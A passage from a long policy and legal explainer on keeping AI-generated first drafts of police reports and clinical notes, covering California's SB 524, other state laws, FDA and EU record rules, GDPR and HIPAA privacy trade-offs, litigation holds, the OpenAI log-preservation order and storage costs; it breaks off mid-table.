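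### California's first-draft rule

SB 524 created section 13663 of the California Penal Code, which defines a first draft as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence". The official report is the final version that the officer signs. An agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. Axon gives agencies the option of deleting a draft along with the last of the draft's recordings. An agency that uses this option will break the rule whenever it keeps the report longer than the recordings.

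For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video or audio it worked from. The agency doesn't have to keep the recording under this section, so the trail could refer to a file that no longer exists. It also doesn't have to record the model's version, the prompt or the details the officer typed in beforehand, so a first draft with "at" would not settle the Ortiz case.

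Under the section, a draft "shall not constitute an officer's statement". Lawyers often challenge witnesses by pointing out that they gave a different account earlier. If the software writes "at" and the officer corrects it to "to", this rule should keep a lawyer from presenting "at" as the officer's first account. The section does not stop the lawyer from using the draft to show what the software wrote.

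The vendor may not share, sell or otherwise use information an agency provides for AI processing, except for the agency's own purposes or under a court order. But it may access the processed data for troubleshooting, bias mitigation, accuracy improvement or "system refinement". It's unclear whether this access exception lets the vendor train its model on pairs of drafts and signed reports. Training is arguably a kind of refinement, but the exception only lets the vendor "access" the data, while the main rule restricts how it may "use" it. An agency that cares whether its data is used for training should address this in the contract.

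The definitions also seem to exclude the case where an officer types notes into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a report. The section covers software that drafts a report from body-camera or in-car recordings, or from an officer's dictated report.

Requiring agencies to keep the "initial" draft could also preserve the wrong text. Suppose the officer finds the first draft too long, asks the software for a shorter one and edits that. An agency that keeps only the first draft has followed the wording of the law, but anyone who compares that draft with the signed report will attribute the software's changes to the officer. Keeping both drafts would avoid this.

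The word "solely" is also hard to apply, because Draft One's narrative includes details the officer supplies. The sensible reading is that a first draft is the software's text before anyone edits it, since otherwise an officer could avoid the duty to keep it by typing in a single detail.

Section 13663 sets no penalty for losing a first draft and does not specify how courts should treat a report whose draft is missing. EFF promised to monitor whether departments comply, but defence lawyers who ask for the draft in individual cases may be a more effective check.

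### How the bill became narrower

SB 524 would originally have preserved much more. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB524 Compare Versions* (2025) includes the text of 26 March 2025, which was the version before the Senate's public safety committee when it voted in April:

| | Text of 26 March 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts to keep | Every draft before the final report | The first draft |
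| Access to drafts | "Ready access" | No requirement |
| Edits | The software keeps every change made by the person preparing the report | No requirement |
| People named in the audit trail | Whoever used the AI and whoever changed the report | Whoever used the AI |
| Status of a draft | Not addressed | Not the officer's statement |
| Limits on vendors | None | No use beyond the agency's purposes, with exceptions |

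By 25 June the bill required only the first draft to be kept, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025). This analysis was for a July hearing at which the committee proposed the limits on vendors. The Assembly made its last changes on 3 September, including definitions of "first draft" and "official report". The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 524* (2025) lists these definitions among the amendments that limited the bill's reach.

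Police groups had pushed for the narrowing. The Peace Officers Research Association of California (PORAC), which lobbies for police unions, said in KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) that keeping every draft and interim version would have burdened short-staffed forces and created "broad liability". In its letter in the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final vote, PORAC feared that an honest mistake in storing drafts could look like deliberate noncompliance, and that officers might then face discipline or accusations of falsifying reports.

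The California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, told legislators in the same analysis that Draft One already offered everything the bill required and that agencies would only have to adjust the settings. This was wrong about the most important requirement, storing the first draft, which Axon had designed Draft One not to do. The claim was roughly right about the other requirements. The Fresno police told KVPR that Draft One already produced the disclosure, the officer's acknowledgement and the audit trail, and that they didn't expect the new law to be especially burdensome. Apart from storing first drafts, they only had to get the disclosure onto every printed page.

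Legislators also had a cost estimate for the roughly 600 agencies that would have to adopt a policy and make sure their tools complied. The total was "possibly in excess of $150,000", or about $250 per agency. Even if the true figure is several times higher, cost is a weak argument against keeping one text file per report. The estimate doesn't cover keeping a full editing history, which the bill no longer required by then.

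In the Ortiz case, the two versions kept under the enacted law would show whether someone changed "to" to "at" after the software had finished, but not who did. The law's audit trail names only the officer who used the AI, and a supervisor could have made the change. Under the March text, the records would have identified the person who made it.

Changes that someone later reversed are lost as well. Suppose the draft has "to", the officer changes it to "at", and a supervisor who has watched the video changes it back. The first draft and the signed report both have "to", so Reid's lawyer will never learn that the officer tried to make the approach sound like an attack. For an auditor counting errors and corrections, though, those two texts are nearly as good as a complete history.

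### Other states

Utah legislated first, but its law doesn't require agencies to keep the AI draft. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (SB 180, 2025) took effect on 7 May 2025 and requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy on generative AI. Any police report or other law enforcement record created wholly or partly with generative AI must contain a disclaimer and the author's certification that he or she "has read and reviewed the report or record for accuracy".

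This rule is broader than California's in one respect, because it covers any generative AI and any law enforcement record, including a police report generated by a general-purpose chatbot. But Reid's lawyer would learn only that AI had helped write the report. The certification doesn't help much either, because an officer who overlooked "at" would sign it in good faith, and one who had added the word would presumably sign it too.

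Utah considered a stronger law in 2026. A February version of SB 205, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have required agencies to publish their AI policies online, with a list of the safeguards each tool offers. For each safeguard, such as a minimum amount of editing or the insertion of obvious errors, the policy would have had to state whether the agency requires it and whether officers can turn it off. That version did not require agencies to keep the original draft. The Senate passed the bill 28–0, but according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), the House returned it and the Senate filed it on 6 March, so it apparently did not become law.

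*Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) compares AI laws that affect police in California, Texas, Colorado and Utah. It describes only California's law as requiring agencies to keep drafts. The Texas and Colorado laws cover AI much more broadly, including rules on biometric identification and discrimination by automated systems.

Wyoming has no rule on drafts or disclosure, although police in Casper, Evanston and Sheridan are testing AI tools. Fedore (2026), in *Wyoming Police Departments Testing AI To Generate Reports, Look At Evidence*, asked lawyers on both sides of criminal cases what they would want. Gay Woodhouse, a former state attorney general and federal prosecutor, would keep the original output and the evidence the software used. Keith Nachbar, a defence lawyer, wants the unedited draft so that he can compare it with the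 finished report.

Nachbar's reason concerns the officer's memory as well as tracing errors. Officers reread their reports before they testify, often months after the event. If the software wrote that a suspect reached into his waistband when he only reached towards it, the officer may come to remember it that way. Cross-examination is less useful against a witness who sincerely believes the mistake. A stored draft can show that the detail was in the software's text before the officer edited it, though it can't restore the officer's memory.

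Where the legislature hasn't acted, prosecutors can set their own conditions, because police need prosecutors to accept their reports. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, refused AI-assisted narratives. In November 2026, the Maricopa County office emailed police agencies a warning about disclosing AI use, ABC15 reported. A prosecutor who can require disclosure could also require police to keep the AI draft.

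### Older rules about changing records

People traditionally correct a mistake in a paper laboratory notebook or hospital chart by crossing it out with a single line, so that the old entry stays legible, and adding the date and their initials. Regulators have extended this practice to computer records.

In the United States, a federal regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, applies to electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, such as those on how a company made and tested a batch of a drug. Section 11.10(e) requires secure, time-stamped audit trails of actions that "create, modify, or delete electronic records", and changes to a record "shall not obscure previously recorded information". The company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce the audit-trail provision on its own, but companies must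 still obey any other FDA rule against obscuring earlier entries.

The European equivalent is Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). The 2011 edition is milder because it only tells companies to consider, based on a risk assessment, keeping a system-generated record of "all GMP-relevant changes and deletions". It also asks them to document the reason for each change or deletion.

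A stricter draft revision from July 2025 would have the system automatically log users' manual changes, with the old and new values. The accompanying draft Annex 22 on AI advises against using generative AI in critical manufacturing applications. If companies follow that advice, their most important records won't have an AI draft to preserve.

American rules on medical records follow the same principle. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, instructs the reviewers who check the records behind its payments, in their manual, to look for amendments that are dated, name their author and keep "all original content, without deletion". When a hospital accepts a patient's request for a correction under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, it must at least append the correction to the affected record or link to it, but it doesn't have to erase the old entry.

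### When a draft becomes a record

All these rules assume that a record already exists. An AI draft on a doctor's screen may not be one yet.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts testimony that an AI system described a patient with HIV as an "intravenous drug user" when the patient had only mentioned pine needles in the yard. If the doctor signs the note and corrects the mistake a week later, the false description should remain in the record's history, with the date of the correction. If the doctor deletes the description before signing, there is no completed entry to amend, and the amendment rules don't require anyone to keep the deleted words.

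The amendment rules preserve the model's errors that a doctor corrects after signing, but can lose those the doctor corrects before signing. Auditors have more need for the second group to be preserved, because only drafts can reveal those errors.

The same gap exists in drug manufacturing. Suppose a company has a language model write the report on a failed batch. If the software saves the draft in the company's quality system as version 1, the audit trail should show every later change. But if the draft appears in a side window and an employee corrects it before saving, the trail may begin with the corrected text. The correction doesn't obscure "previously recorded information", because the system never recorded the draft.

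Part 11 can reasonably be read as reaching further. In its 2018 guidance on data integrity, the FDA says that data become a record when a company generates them to meet a manufacturing requirement. The company must save them at that time and may not hold them in temporary memory, where someone could alter them first. The FDA had laboratory tests in mind, because chemists who could see a result before the system saved it could discard a failing test and run another.

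Whether these rules cover an AI draft probably depends on what the company uses the model for. If a model counts particles in a photograph of a vial and the company relies on the count to release the batch, the count is a test result, and an employee shouldn't be able to change it without leaving a record of the change. If the model only suggests wording for an employee's own account of what went wrong, the required record is arguably the employee's account, and the suggestion is closer to a colleague's advice. A model's draft of a report on a failed batch can include both, such as a summary of the test results and a proposed cause in the same paragraph.

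Whether drafts are kept therefore depends a lot on the software's design. If a scribe works inside the record system, as at Irvine, the archive may hold every draft, but if doctors paste in corrected text from a separate window, it may hold none. The doctors do the same work either way, and a vendor could switch a customer from one setup to the other with an update.

California's section 13663 largely avoids the problem because it defines a first draft by what produced it. The agency's duty to keep the draft doesn't depend on whether an officer saved the text or inserted it into a report form. The duty applies only if the officer eventually produces an official report with AI. If the officer reads the draft, abandons it and writes the report from scratch, the section arguably requires nothing, although the officer may have picked up a mistaken detail from the draft.

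### Logs under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its release, or monitoring its operation in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

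These duties don't mention the text of an output. A log entry with the time, the user, the model version and a note that the system finished a draft could satisfy the wording even if the draft was gone. A regulator might object that a provider can't identify some risks without the text. For example, if a scribe keeps writing "one pump" instead of a dose, the logged events would still look normal.

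Article 12 of the Act lists the minimum that logs must contain for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The list includes the input data that led to a match. Article 12 has no such list for systems that write documents. Its logging duties also concern events that the AI system generates, so they may not cover changes a doctor or officer later makes to the text in another program.

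Many writing tools may not be high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk police uses includes software for evaluating the reliability of evidence, but not report writing itself. A medical scribe could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside body's approval, though one that only writes up the visit may not be.

Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes that led to the 2026 amendments. It proposed a latest start date of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not propose changing the wording of the logging duties.

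Even when these rules apply, the six-month minimum is short for a criminal case. If a police force in the EU used a high-risk system to write a report like Reid's and kept the logs for only six months, they would be gone 18 months before a trial held two years after the report. Even if the logs survived, they might show only that the system produced a draft that evening, not whether the draft contained the word "at".

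## What privacy and legal risks come with keeping drafts?

Some laws require organisations to keep records, but others require them to delete personal information they no longer need. This conflict is more acute for drafts than for final versions, because drafts can contain personal information that editors later removed.

Stored drafts can preserve false statements that editors removed. In one case, an AI system called a patient with HIV an "intravenous drug user" when the patient had only mentioned pine needles. If the doctor corrects such an error before signing, the chart is right, but a stored draft still connects the patient's name with drug use. Someone who finds the draft without the signed note may have no reason to doubt it.

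Editors also remove things that are true but private. EndoAI's *Technology News Ethics, Regulation, and Responsible Use* (2026) describes an ethics opinion arguing that documenting sensitive facts, such as a patient's immigration status, often does more harm than good, and that scribes might include them anyway. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that doctors used to keep asides and off-the-record remarks out of the chart by not writing them down. With a scribe, they may have to delete these remarks, and a stored draft preserves them. A diff can be even more revealing because it singles out the deleted words.

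### One draft under the GDPR

Suppose a patient at a clinic in Dublin tells her doctor that she scratched her arm on pine needles and is worried because her husband's visa has expired. The AI scribe's draft reads, "Intravenous drug use. Stress due to husband's expired visa." The doctor changes this to "Scratches on forearm. Stress at home" and signs the note. The clinic wants to keep the draft to audit the scribe.

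The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people whether or not it is true. Misrai and colleagues explain that a recording of a consultation ordinarily counts as health data, which has stricter rules, and the same should apply to a draft note made from it. The sentence about the visa is also the husband's personal data, although he wasn't there.

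Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the most relevant principles. One of them, purpose limitation, requires the clinic to collect data for specific purposes and bars later uses that are incompatible with them. Measuring how often the scribe makes mistakes is a specific purpose, unlike keeping every draft in case it becomes useful.

Data minimisation limits the clinic to keeping what it needs for that purpose. The auditor needs "Intravenous drug use", because that is the error, but probably not the patient's name. It is harder to decide whether to keep the sentence about the husband's visa. To learn why the doctor cut it, an auditor has to see either the sentence or a label such as "private detail about a relative", and the label is enough for most counts. Canadian privacy law raises a similar question, and Aird & Berlis' *The Rise of AI Scribes* advises health providers to consider whether they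 need to keep every recording and transcript the scribe creates.

Under the GDPR's accuracy principle, whether data is accurate depends on its purpose, so a draft that makes a false statement about a patient's drug use can still be an accurate record of what the software wrote. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Nowak*, a 2017 case about exam scripts under the law that preceded the GDPR. Candidates can't have their wrong answers corrected afterwards, because the script is meant to show what they knew on the day. The clinic can use this argument only if it treats the draft as a test result for the software. It should label the draft as unreviewed machine output, record that the doctor rejected the statement, and keep it where nobody will use it to treat the patient.

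Storage limitation means the clinic may keep a draft that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. If the clinic audits a sample of drafts every three months, it has little reason to keep the rest after each audit. For audio, Misrai and colleagues suggest a short retention period with restricted access, lasting until the doctor has checked the transcript or long enough for a quality check. The clinic would then delete the audio and audit pseudonymised transcripts, in which codes replace names. If the clinic can still match the codes to patients, these transcripts are personal data and need a deletion date too.

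The patient can ask for a copy of her data and may find the draft in it. Article 16 gives her the right to have inaccurate data corrected. Overwriting "Intravenous drug use" would destroy the error that the auditor wanted to count, so the clinic would probably offer to attach a correction instead.

She may prefer to have the draft erased. Article 17 gives her that right if the clinic no longer needs the draft. She also has it if the clinic relied on her consent, she withdraws that consent, and no other legal ground applies. But the clinic can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or if another law requires it to keep the data. If she has complained about her treatment, the clinic may therefore be entitled to keep the draft. Her husband has the same rights, and the clinic has a much weaker reason to keep a record of his visa status.

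American patients have less control. HIPAA gives them the right to copy and ask to amend the "designated record set", which includes the medical record and anything else used to make decisions about them. According to the law firm McDermott, this right doesn't extend to drafts of that set. A patient might therefore have no way under HIPAA to correct a false draft, or even to find out that one exists.

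### Permission to audit is not permission to train

A year later, the scribe's vendor asks the clinic for its drafts and signed notes to train the next model. The clinic has the files, but it kept them for a different purpose.

When neither consent nor a specific law covers the new use, the clinic should consider the factors listed in Article 6(4) of the GDPR. These include how closely the two purposes are connected, the context in which the clinic collected the data, how sensitive the data are, what the new use could mean for the patient, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation. Checking the scribe that wrote a patient's note is closely connected with her care. Improving a product that the vendor sells to other hospitals is less so, and the sensitivity of health data also counts against it. Strong safeguards would help the clinic's case, but the clinic would still need one of the special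 grounds that the GDPR requires for health data, such as explicit consent. Misrai and colleagues stress that consent to recording is separate from consent to care and from the legal basis for any later use of the recording, so a patient who agreed to let a scribe listen has not agreed to let the company train on the result.

The law in the United States is broadly similar. Foley & Lardner's *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care* explains that vendors often retrain scribes on earlier visits or on notes that clinicians have edited. This generally requires the patient's authorisation unless it counts as part of the provider's own "health care operations". A vendor can argue that a better scribe helps the hospital, but the argument is weaker if the training mainly benefits other customers. California's SB 524 makes a similar distinction for police reports, though its exception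 for "system refinement" makes the distinction less clear.

In *AI Transcription Tools Under Scrutiny* (2026), Goodwin warns that some licence terms let vendors keep recordings and transcripts indefinitely, share them or train on them. Van Alstin (2026), in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, describes a parent's lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, which uses an AI scribe from Abridge. The parent alleges that recordings went to Abridge's servers and helped improve its products, that the hospital didn't properly obtain consent for this, and that nobody told the family the scribe was on. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. Even if it wins, the case shows that a hospital may have to prove which permission it obtained for which use.

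### Stored text that a model repeats

Training also creates a risk that the model will memorize a passage and reproduce it for an unrelated user, even after the clinic deletes its files.

SFT on the signed Dublin note would teach the model to write "Scratches on forearm", which is harmless. The false statement enters training only if the developer uses the draft. Preference optimisation trains the model away from the draft, which should make it less likely to repeat the false statement. The risk is greater if the developer trains a model to imitate old drafts, as Berger and colleagues did.

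A lawsuit over news articles has produced one estimate of how often a model repeats its training text. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI gave this figure in its own defence, and the figure is weak evidence about medical drafts. Someone trying to extract a patient's details would probably succeed more often than ordinary users do by accident, but a sentence in a single draft is less likely to resurface than an article that many websites have copied.

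If the patient later has her draft erased, a model already trained on it doesn't change. The developer might have to retrain the model without that draft to be sure of removing its effect. Removing names and private details before training is much easier, though the developer has to find them all.

### Watching the people who edit

An edit triple also records somebody's work. A manager with access to the archive could rank doctors by how much they change the drafts, even though this depends partly on their specialty and is a poor measure of care. Doctors who knew about the ranking could improve their position by rewording sentences that were already fine, which would make their edits less useful to auditors and to anyone training a model on them.

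Misrai and colleagues discuss this problem for audits of visit transcripts. The EU's AI Act treats systems that monitor and evaluate people's performance at work as high-risk, which would likely include an audit tool that a hospital uses to evaluate clinicians. The classification depends on the tool's purpose. A program that only counts changed words may not be AI at all, and a language model that sorts anonymous edits to find the scribe's weaknesses doesn't evaluate workers. The same model probably becomes high-risk if the hospital uses its results, with doctors' names attached, in appraisals.

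Misrai and colleagues recommend that a body outside the clinicians' line of management run the audits, that clinicians be able to contest a finding before anyone records it, and that the hospital not use the data for discipline. If a hospital stores doctors' edits under codes, a quality committee could hold the key that links the codes to names. If a doctor missed many wrong doses, the committee could then offer help without telling the doctor's manager.

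Such a barrier inside the hospital doesn't bind a court. The Criterion AI's *AI Medical Scribe Litigation Playbook*, a guide for people suing over AI scribes, recommends using the edit history to argue about whether the physician meaningfully reviewed the note or just signed it.

### Why hospitals delete visit records

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. This is a large part of why hospitals hesitate to keep what a scribe produces. Goodwin points out that transcripts turn conversations into lasting, searchable records, which gives lawyers more to demand and read. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* adds that one visit can generate audio, a transcript, a summary, a draft note and system logs, and that these may preserve side comments and half-finished thoughts.

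Some lawyers advise hospitals to keep AI drafts and logs out of the patient's chart. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Flynn warns that keeping too much also creates legal exposure, and that extra AI material makes the clinical note less clear. Shah would put content that the clinician has reviewed in the record, keep drafts under a separate retention policy, and store logs and confidence scores in technical files. He wants organisations to keep this second archive to show how they managed the risk of using AI.

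Keeping drafts separate from the official record protects the Dublin patient from a future doctor who might read "Intravenous drug use" and believe it. It protects a hospital less in a lawsuit, because the other side can request the separate archive too. McDermott also warns that a busy doctor who knows there is a transcript may put off finishing the note, making the transcript more likely to become part of the official record by default. If a colleague treats the patient from an unsigned draft in the meantime, the hospital will struggle to argue that the draft was only a writing aid.

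In August 2026 a trial court in Washington state supported the view that this material is separate from the record. Henry reports on the case, *Raphael v. Mantei*, in *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. A patient wanted the scribe's recording of a telehealth visit that had ended with her physician saying she was withdrawing as her doctor. The state's health information law gives patients access to their records but exempts information compiled solely for administrative purposes. The judge ruled that helping a physician write a note was such a purpose.

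The American Medical Association and two state associations had argued that recordings and transcripts are temporary tools, like dictation or handwritten notes, and that only the final note reflects the physician's professional judgment. They also want recordings and transcripts protected from discovery. The ruling doesn't provide that protection, since it concerns a patient's request under the records law. A patient who sues for malpractice would request them under different rules, and other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling.

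Public bodies may also have to release the drafts they keep. The Network for Public Health Law's *Generative AI and Health Departments Legal Considerations and Risks* (2025) cites a San Jose policy under which anyone may be able to request the prompts and outputs that city staff have kept. Exemptions for health and police records will often protect a draft, but a health department can't assume that its working drafts are private.

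### The case for keeping them

Goodman and Morgan made the best-known objection to deletion in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2025. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's summary of their article, says that most American hospitals, and perhaps all, delete visit transcripts once the doctor has finalised the note. Hospitals rarely publish their policies, so this claim is based on conversations among colleagues and in research and legal networks. The timing suits the hospitals because the transcript lasts long enough for the doctor to edit the note but is gone before a patient's lawyer would normally file a suit.

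Goodman and Morgan argue that hospitals see transcripts as "digital exhaust", a by-product with risks and few benefits, because the lawyers who advise on retention hear mostly about the risks. Without transcripts, researchers can't check how often AI scribes invent things or whether doctors notice. In the article's hypothetical example, a patient describes back pain "like fire across the side" that hurts to touch but doesn't get worse with movement. The AI's note reduces this to musculoskeletal back pain and recommends physical therapy, leaving out details that could point to shingles without a rash. Scribe companies that keep transcripts with identifying details removed can use them to build products, while the hospitals that supplied them have nothing to study.

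The article suggests that hospitals could reduce the legal risk by permanently removing identifying details, or by keeping some transcripts strictly for quality improvement, which may protect them from discovery. For transcripts that researchers can still link to patients, legislators could create a safe harbour or a period during which malpractice lawyers can't obtain them.

Most of this applies to drafts as well, but each form of protection has a drawback. A draft without a name or a link to the signed note can show that the scribe sometimes writes "one pump", but nobody can use it to find the patient who got the wrong dose. If the only copy of a draft is in a legally protected quality file, a patient harmed by the error may be unable to prove how it happened.

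Deleting drafts and transcripts can hurt doctors too. Suppose a patient and doctor agree to stop tacrolimus, but the AI scribe writes "Continue tacrolimus" and the doctor signs the note without noticing. The patient keeps taking the drug, becomes seriously ill and sues. The signed note alone makes it look as though the doctor made a dangerous decision. The transcript would show that the doctor made the right decision and told the patient, and the draft would show that the software introduced the mistake. The doctor would still have to explain signing a false note, but that is a different accusation from prescribing the wrong treatment. Misrai and colleagues agree that a transcript can help a doctor's defence, but add that it won't in every dispute.

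Patients increasingly make their own recordings, and a hospital that has deleted its transcript has nothing to compare those recordings with.

Nobody yet knows how often stored drafts would hurt or help doctors in court. Healthcare Dive reports no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, although Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, says such cases may exist and take a long time to emerge. The lawyers' warnings are therefore predictions based on other kinds of records.

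### When deletion becomes destruction of evidence

Vendors and hospitals differ widely in how long they keep recordings and transcripts. Oman Observer reported that UCLA Health keeps both for 14 days and that Dragon Copilot has a 90-day limit, which are at the shorter end. Midwest Medical Edition's *Virtual Scribing* mentions a major vendor that holds recordings for a year, though it also describes a trend towards shorter periods. Patients may have no say. According to Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, a man who sued Sharp, a San Diego provider, in November 2025 found out from his medical notes that a scribe had recorded his appointment. He alleges that Sharp told him the audio would stay on the vendor's servers for about 30 days and that it couldn't remove the file sooner.

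A hospital's record system may keep a model's draft longer than the recording it was based on. An investigator can then see that the doctor changed a dose in the draft but can't check which dose the doctor said aloud.

A hospital can generally delete drafts after a short period if no other rule requires keeping them, but it has to suspend deletion when it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which lawyers call a litigation hold. Suppose a clinic deletes drafts after 30 days, and a patient has a seizure because of a wrong Keppra dose. If the clinic first hears about the seizure on day 40, the draft is gone and the clinic has probably done nothing wrong. If the patient's family threatens to sue on day 10, the clinic must keep the draft past its scheduled deletion on day 30. It also has to tell the vendor, which may hold the only copy. Foley & Lardner advises hospitals to write these procedures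 into their contracts.

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence that a party should have kept. It applies when the party did not take reasonable steps to keep the evidence and it cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to remedy that harm. The most severe penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the draft was unfavourable or deciding the case against the clinic, require proof that the clinic meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. A clinic that forgot to switch off automatic deletion would usually face the milder measures. Most malpractice cases go to state courts, whose rules vary.

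A clinic that deletes every draft on a fixed schedule, and can show that it stops deleting them when a dispute arises, is in a much better position than one that deletes selectively. But it still loses any evidence in the deleted drafts that could have helped its case.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can also override a retention period by making a company keep what its users have deleted. *The New York Times* and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence of how it used their articles. In January 2025, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve all its logs, but asked whether the company could set aside the chats that users had asked to delete, or anonymise them.

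On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. The order applied even if a user had chosen to delete the data or a privacy law might require its deletion. It had no end date and covered people with no connection to the lawsuit. OpenAI told customers that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu.

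Three days later, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc Copyright*, denied OpenAI's request to reconsider but left it free to ask again. At a hearing that month, she said that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, as Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports. OpenAI then took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order forced it to abandon its commitment to let users decide whether it kept their conversations. Stein left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

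The two sides eventually negotiated an end to OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the duty ended on 26 September 2025, about four and a half months after it began. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving data from certain accounts.

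Suppose a doctor in Chicago used a personal ChatGPT account in June 2025 to draft a letter about a patient, then corrected the letter and deleted the chat. OpenAI had to keep the draft because of a legal dispute about newspaper articles. If the doctor had done the same in October, OpenAI could have deleted the draft on its usual schedule, unless the account was on the list of those whose chats it still had to keep. A hospital that promises patients that a vendor will delete drafts after 30 days should therefore add that a court may require the vendor to keep them longer.

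In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. That July, the publishers asked the court to penalize OpenAI. In ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), a lawyer for the *Daily News* accuses the company of "hiding and destroying evidence". Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports the claim that OpenAI deleted logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search them for the publishers' content. Darth Sahara's *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (2026) reports that the publishers also accuse OpenAI of hiding samples of tens of millions of chats and making the data it did hand over unfit for analysis. 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI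 rejects the accusations and says it was protecting its users.

In early November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether they could win without a full trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The missing logs could make OpenAI's count of 24 verbatim outputs less reliable. If people who used ChatGPT to copy articles were more likely to delete their chats, as Stein thought possible, a count based only on surviving chats would be too low.

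## How little can be kept, and what does storage cost?

Storage space is rarely a good reason to delete drafts, because text takes up so little of it. Privacy and legal risk are better reasons. An organisation can reduce both by storing less of each draft, storing fewer drafts or deleting them sooner, but it then loses some of what auditors, investigators or developers might need.

### What a year of drafts costs

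A draft of about 650 words takes up roughly 4 kilobytes. A large scribe company that stored a million of them a day would add 4 gigabytes daily, or about 1.5 terabytes a year, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, wrote in March 2026 that it charges slightly over 2 cents per gigabyte, a monthly rate. At 2.3 cents, storing a full year of drafts costs a little over $30 a month.

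Kovar (2026) reports in *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* that NetApp, which sells storage systems to businesses, recently raised its prices for hard-drive products by up to 40%. If cloud prices rose as much, the company's monthly cloud storage bill would still be under $50.

Uploading the drafts can cost more than storing them. A worked example on AWS's *Amazon S3* pricing page uses a rate of half a cent per 1,000 uploads. At that rate, uploading a million drafts a day separately would cost $5 a day, or about $150 a month. The company could pack 1,000 drafts into each file and pay half a cent a day instead, but would then have to rewrite a whole file whenever one patient had a draft erased.

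Moving small files to cheaper storage can also raise costs. AWS charges 1.25 cents per gigabyte in its tier for rarely used files, but it bills every file as at least 128 kilobytes. A 4-kilobyte draft in its own file would cost about 17 times as much there as in standard storage.

Half an hour of audio at 64 kilobits per second takes up 14.4 megabytes, as much as 3,600 drafts. If the company recorded a million half-hour visits a day and kept the audio for a year, it would pay over $100,000 a month. A transcript of one visit might have 4,500 words and take up 27 kilobytes, so keeping the transcript and the draft without the audio saves more than 99% of the space.

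For text, staff time is likely to cost far more than storage. Staff have to decide who may open the archive, check who has opened it, and find drafts when a court or a patient asks for them. AWS doesn't charge for delete requests, but staff still have to make sure no copies remain in backups or on a vendor's servers. If staff time costs $50 an hour and one legal request takes eight hours, that request costs $400, about as much as storing all 365 million drafts for another year. A data breach could cost much more, and the potential harm grows with the number of patients in the archive.

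### Keeping less than the full draft

The table compares six things an organisation could store in addition to the final version:

| What it stores | Counting the model's errors | Explaining one disputed document | Training a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full draft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A reverse diff, which turns the final version back into the draft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
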